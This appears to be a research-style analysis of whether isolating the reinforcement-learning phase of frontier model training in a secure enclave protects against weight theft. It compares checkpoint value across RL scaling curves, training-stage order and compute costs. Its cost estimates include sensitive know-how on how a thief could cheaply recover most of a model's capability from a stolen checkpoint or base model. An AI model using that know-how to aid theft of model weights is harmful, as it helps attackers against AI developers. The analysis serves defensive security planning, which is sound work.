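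Suppose that B is 1 and C_mid is a tenth of the run. The finished model then has 91% of the attainable gain (1 ÷ 1.1). A checkpoint taken at 90% of the compute has 90% of the attainable gain, which is 99% of the finished model's gain. A checkpoint at the halfway point has 92% of the finished model's gain, and one at a tenth of the run has 55%. Isolating only the last tenth of the run would therefore protect about 1% of what RL added.

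Newer studies disagree about whether the ceiling appears in practice. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles. They argue that the curve flattens only after very long training, and that until then performance is log-linear, meaning it rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in RL compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports log-linear growth on the model's training problems, though a launch post is weak evidence. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted log-linear and S-shaped curves to the first 200 updates of two runs, then continued the runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths alone stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the run on maths and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts.

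The disagreement hardly matters for the last tenth of the run. Going from 90% to 100% is only 0.046 of a tenfold increase (log10 of 1 ÷ 0.9). OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 covers four tenfold increases, so if growth is log-linear, the last tenth also accounts for about 1% of the gain there (0.046 ÷ 4).

The table shows the share of the final gain that a thief would get from a checkpoint stolen at each point in the run. All the figures are calculated, and the second and third rows use the values that Khatri and colleagues fitted.

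| Shape of the run | At 10% of the compute | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, B = 1 and C_mid at a tenth of the run | 55% | 92% | 99% |
| 8 billion weights, 100,000 GPU-hours (B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909) | 47% | 95% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout, 50,000 GPU-hours (B = 1.65, C_mid = 4,242) | 58% | 97% | 99.7% |
| Log-linear over four tenfold increases | 75% | 92% | 99% |
| Steep run that stops at C_mid (B = 2) | 2% | 40% | 90% |

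The last row shows a hypothetical run that the developer stops while the model is still improving fast. Even then, the last tenth of the run adds only about a tenth of the gain. To keep just half of the gain inside the enclave in the 8-billion-weight run, a developer would have had to isolate the last 89% of the compute.

Frontier runs may be somewhat closer to the last row than academic ones, because settings that raise the ceiling also tend to delay the gains. When Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, C_mid rose from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found in the *IsoCompute Playbook* that runs with few rollouts per problem improved quickly and then stalled, while runs with many kept improving for longer. A developer with plenty of compute would presumably choose the slower settings, and the second half of its run could be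 worth protecting as a result.

Pass rates on single problems may also understate how much the last part of the run improves the model. If a task takes 100 steps and the chance of getting each step right rises from 99% to 99.5%, the chance of finishing without an error rises from 37% to 61% (0.99^100 and 0.995^100). A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models abruptly learned to solve some kinds of problem after failing at them for a long time. A model could gain a dangerous skill this way late in a run, but a developer could not rely on it happening late.

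### What longer thinking can make up

A thief with an unfinished model can partly compensate by using more inference compute. Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from inference compute and RL compute. In the o1 announcement, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. The o3 chart has a similar slope. Comparing the two models at different lengths of reasoning, Ord also found that o3's tenfold increase in RL improved performance about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens.

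Under this rule, a thief would have to multiply a stolen checkpoint's thinking tokens by the square root of the ratio of the full run's RL compute to the checkpoint's to match the finished model. A checkpoint from 90% of the way through the run would need about 5% more tokens, one from halfway through would need 41% more, and one from 10% of the way through would need about three times as many.

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the 10,000-fold figure deserves caution because Ord read it off a handful of points on axes without numbers. It also argued that better algorithms can make the RL line much steeper. Khatri and colleagues found that their own training recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at far smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to save RL compute while it was a small part of the bill. These are fair objections to Ord's forecast for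 the industry, but they do little to support isolating only the last tenth of the run. If the slope were twice what Ord measured, the thief would need 11% more tokens instead of 5%.

Epoch AI also points out that RL lets a model do some tasks that the earlier version could not do with any amount of thinking. This is a stronger objection to the exchange rate, because a thief can't make up the difference on those tasks by using more tokens. It matters most for a checkpoint from early in the run, before the model has learned to work through long tasks.

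Ord's analysis is also relevant to how large enclaves will need to be. He estimates that a leap comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute, and concludes that scaling up RL stops being cheap once it costs as much as pre-training. If he is right, developers have less reason to keep enlarging their RL runs. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest otherwise, because the best share of the total budget to spend on RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget for their 20-million-weight model grew. But a chess model that small is very different from Grok 4, and neither result yet establishes how much RL a frontier developer will want.

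### When the sensitive skill comes last

Khatri and colleagues' curve describes a fixed model training on a fixed set of problems. If a developer adds a new kind of task near the end, such as finding security flaws in software, the model starts a new curve for that skill, and most of its improvement could come in the last tenth of the run. In that case, someone who stole a checkpoint saved nine-tenths of the way through would have nearly all of the model's general ability but very little of the skill the developer most wanted to protect. This is a good argument for isolating only the last part of the run, but it depends on whether developers train skills in sequence.

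Some developers leave RL on code until the end of the run. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an Nvidia method that runs RL one domain at a time, from general to specialised: human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, code and finally software engineering. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes a test of a five-stage sequence in which code came last and took 22 of 200 batches. An enclave used for only the last 11% of that run would have covered all of its RL on code.

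But *Jais 3* also says the prevailing recipe mixes every domain into each batch, which leaves no sensitive stage to isolate. Where developers use stages, the last one is often the least sensitive, such as the helpfulness training at the end of R1's and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's runs. None of these sequences ends with a stage for hacking or biology, and none was designed to protect a skill from theft.

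A developer could choose the order of the training stages for security, at some loss of model quality. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the best order depends on how the model behaves and that Nvidia had to change it from one version to the next. Specialised stages can also make the model worse at what it learned earlier. Nvidia repairs this with a later round of distillation, in which the model learns from stronger teachers in each domain. If the sensitive stage ran in the enclave, the repair would have to run there too.

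The harder problem is keeping the model from learning the skill in earlier stages. A model trained to fix software has presumably also learned a good deal about breaking it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on the same 48,000 maths problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics one improved while the other got worse. The list of training tasks is therefore a poor guide to what a checkpoint can do. A developer would have to test each checkpoint for the sensitive skill before letting it stay outside the enclave, and move the run inside early if the checkpoint showed the skill.

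A thief could also repeat a short final stage. Someone with the nine-tenths checkpoint already has a strong general model and needs only suitable tasks and a tenth of the run's compute. The developer would then be relying mostly on the secrecy of the tasks and the training method to protect the skill, and would have to guard those as closely as the weights.

### What it costs to redo the RL phase

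The alternative is to isolate the whole RL phase and leave only the pre-trained checkpoint outside. One way to measure the value of that protection is by how much a thief would have to spend to repeat the phase. For R1, that is about $0.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so repeating its RL phase would cost about $245 million if RL took half of that, or $98 million if it took a fifth.

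The next table extends this to checkpoints from later in the run, counting only the compute that remains. The last row uses the high estimate for a frontier run in October 2026.

| RL phase | From the start | From the halfway point | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.3 million | $0.15 million | $0.03 million |
| Grok 4, with RL at half the cost | $245 million | $123 million | $25 million |
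| High estimate for 2026 | $1.2 billion | $600 million | $120 million |

RL accounted for about 5% of the combined compute cost of V3 and R1 ($0.29 million of $5.6 million, with V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours priced at $2 each). A thief who took the V3 checkpoint would have avoided nearly all of that cost, so an enclave for R1's RL would have protected very little of it. An enclave for Grok 4's RL would have protected up to half of that model's compute cost.

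As RL grows, the cost of the enclave and the cost to the thief rise roughly in proportion. At $30 billion per gigawatt, space and equipment for one H100 cost about $51,000 (1.7 kilowatts × $30 per watt), and 30 days of compute on that chip costs $1,440 at $2 an hour. The developer therefore pays about $35 up front for each dollar of compute that the thief has to replace, whether the run is R1's or Grok 4's, though it can use the enclave again for later runs. For R1, the thief's cost would be $0.3 million, which would not discourage anyone capable of stealing the checkpoint. For Grok 4, it would be $245 million, about a quarter of the maximum budget of the attacker in the *SL5 Standard*, which is $1 billion.

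A thief could pay much less by accepting a worse model. Because RL has diminishing returns, protecting only the last tenth of the run is worthless, and repeating the first tenth is cheap for the gain it brings. On the illustrative curve, $25 million of RL on Grok 4's base model would buy 55% of the gain, and on the log-linear curve it would buy 75%.

For tasks with a quick automatic check, the thief may not need RL. Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem before and after RL. In mathematics, the models without RL usually solved more of the problems at least once, although they did worse with a single attempt. The thief could therefore run a stolen base model many times on each problem and keep an answer that passes the check, using up to a thousand times as much compute as a single attempt. This works less well where the base model almost never succeeds.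 On a planning task called BoxNet, RL raised the share of problems Qwen3 solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

Besides compute, a thief repeating the training needs a method that works, and small details matter a great deal. In one experiment by Khatri and colleagues, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. Buying more chips can't fix a poor recipe, because performance levels off too low or the run breaks down. The thief also needs tasks, on which a leading developer may spend more than on compute. However, a better stolen base model needs less RL. Scout passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute, and Shen and colleagues found that models with more pre-training improved faster under RL.

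Access to chips may be a greater obstacle for an attacker than money. Repeating Grok 4's RL would take 123 million H100-hours, or about 17 months on 10,000 H100s. By then the developer would probably have a better model. But the attacker could repeat the first tenth in 51 days on the same chips.
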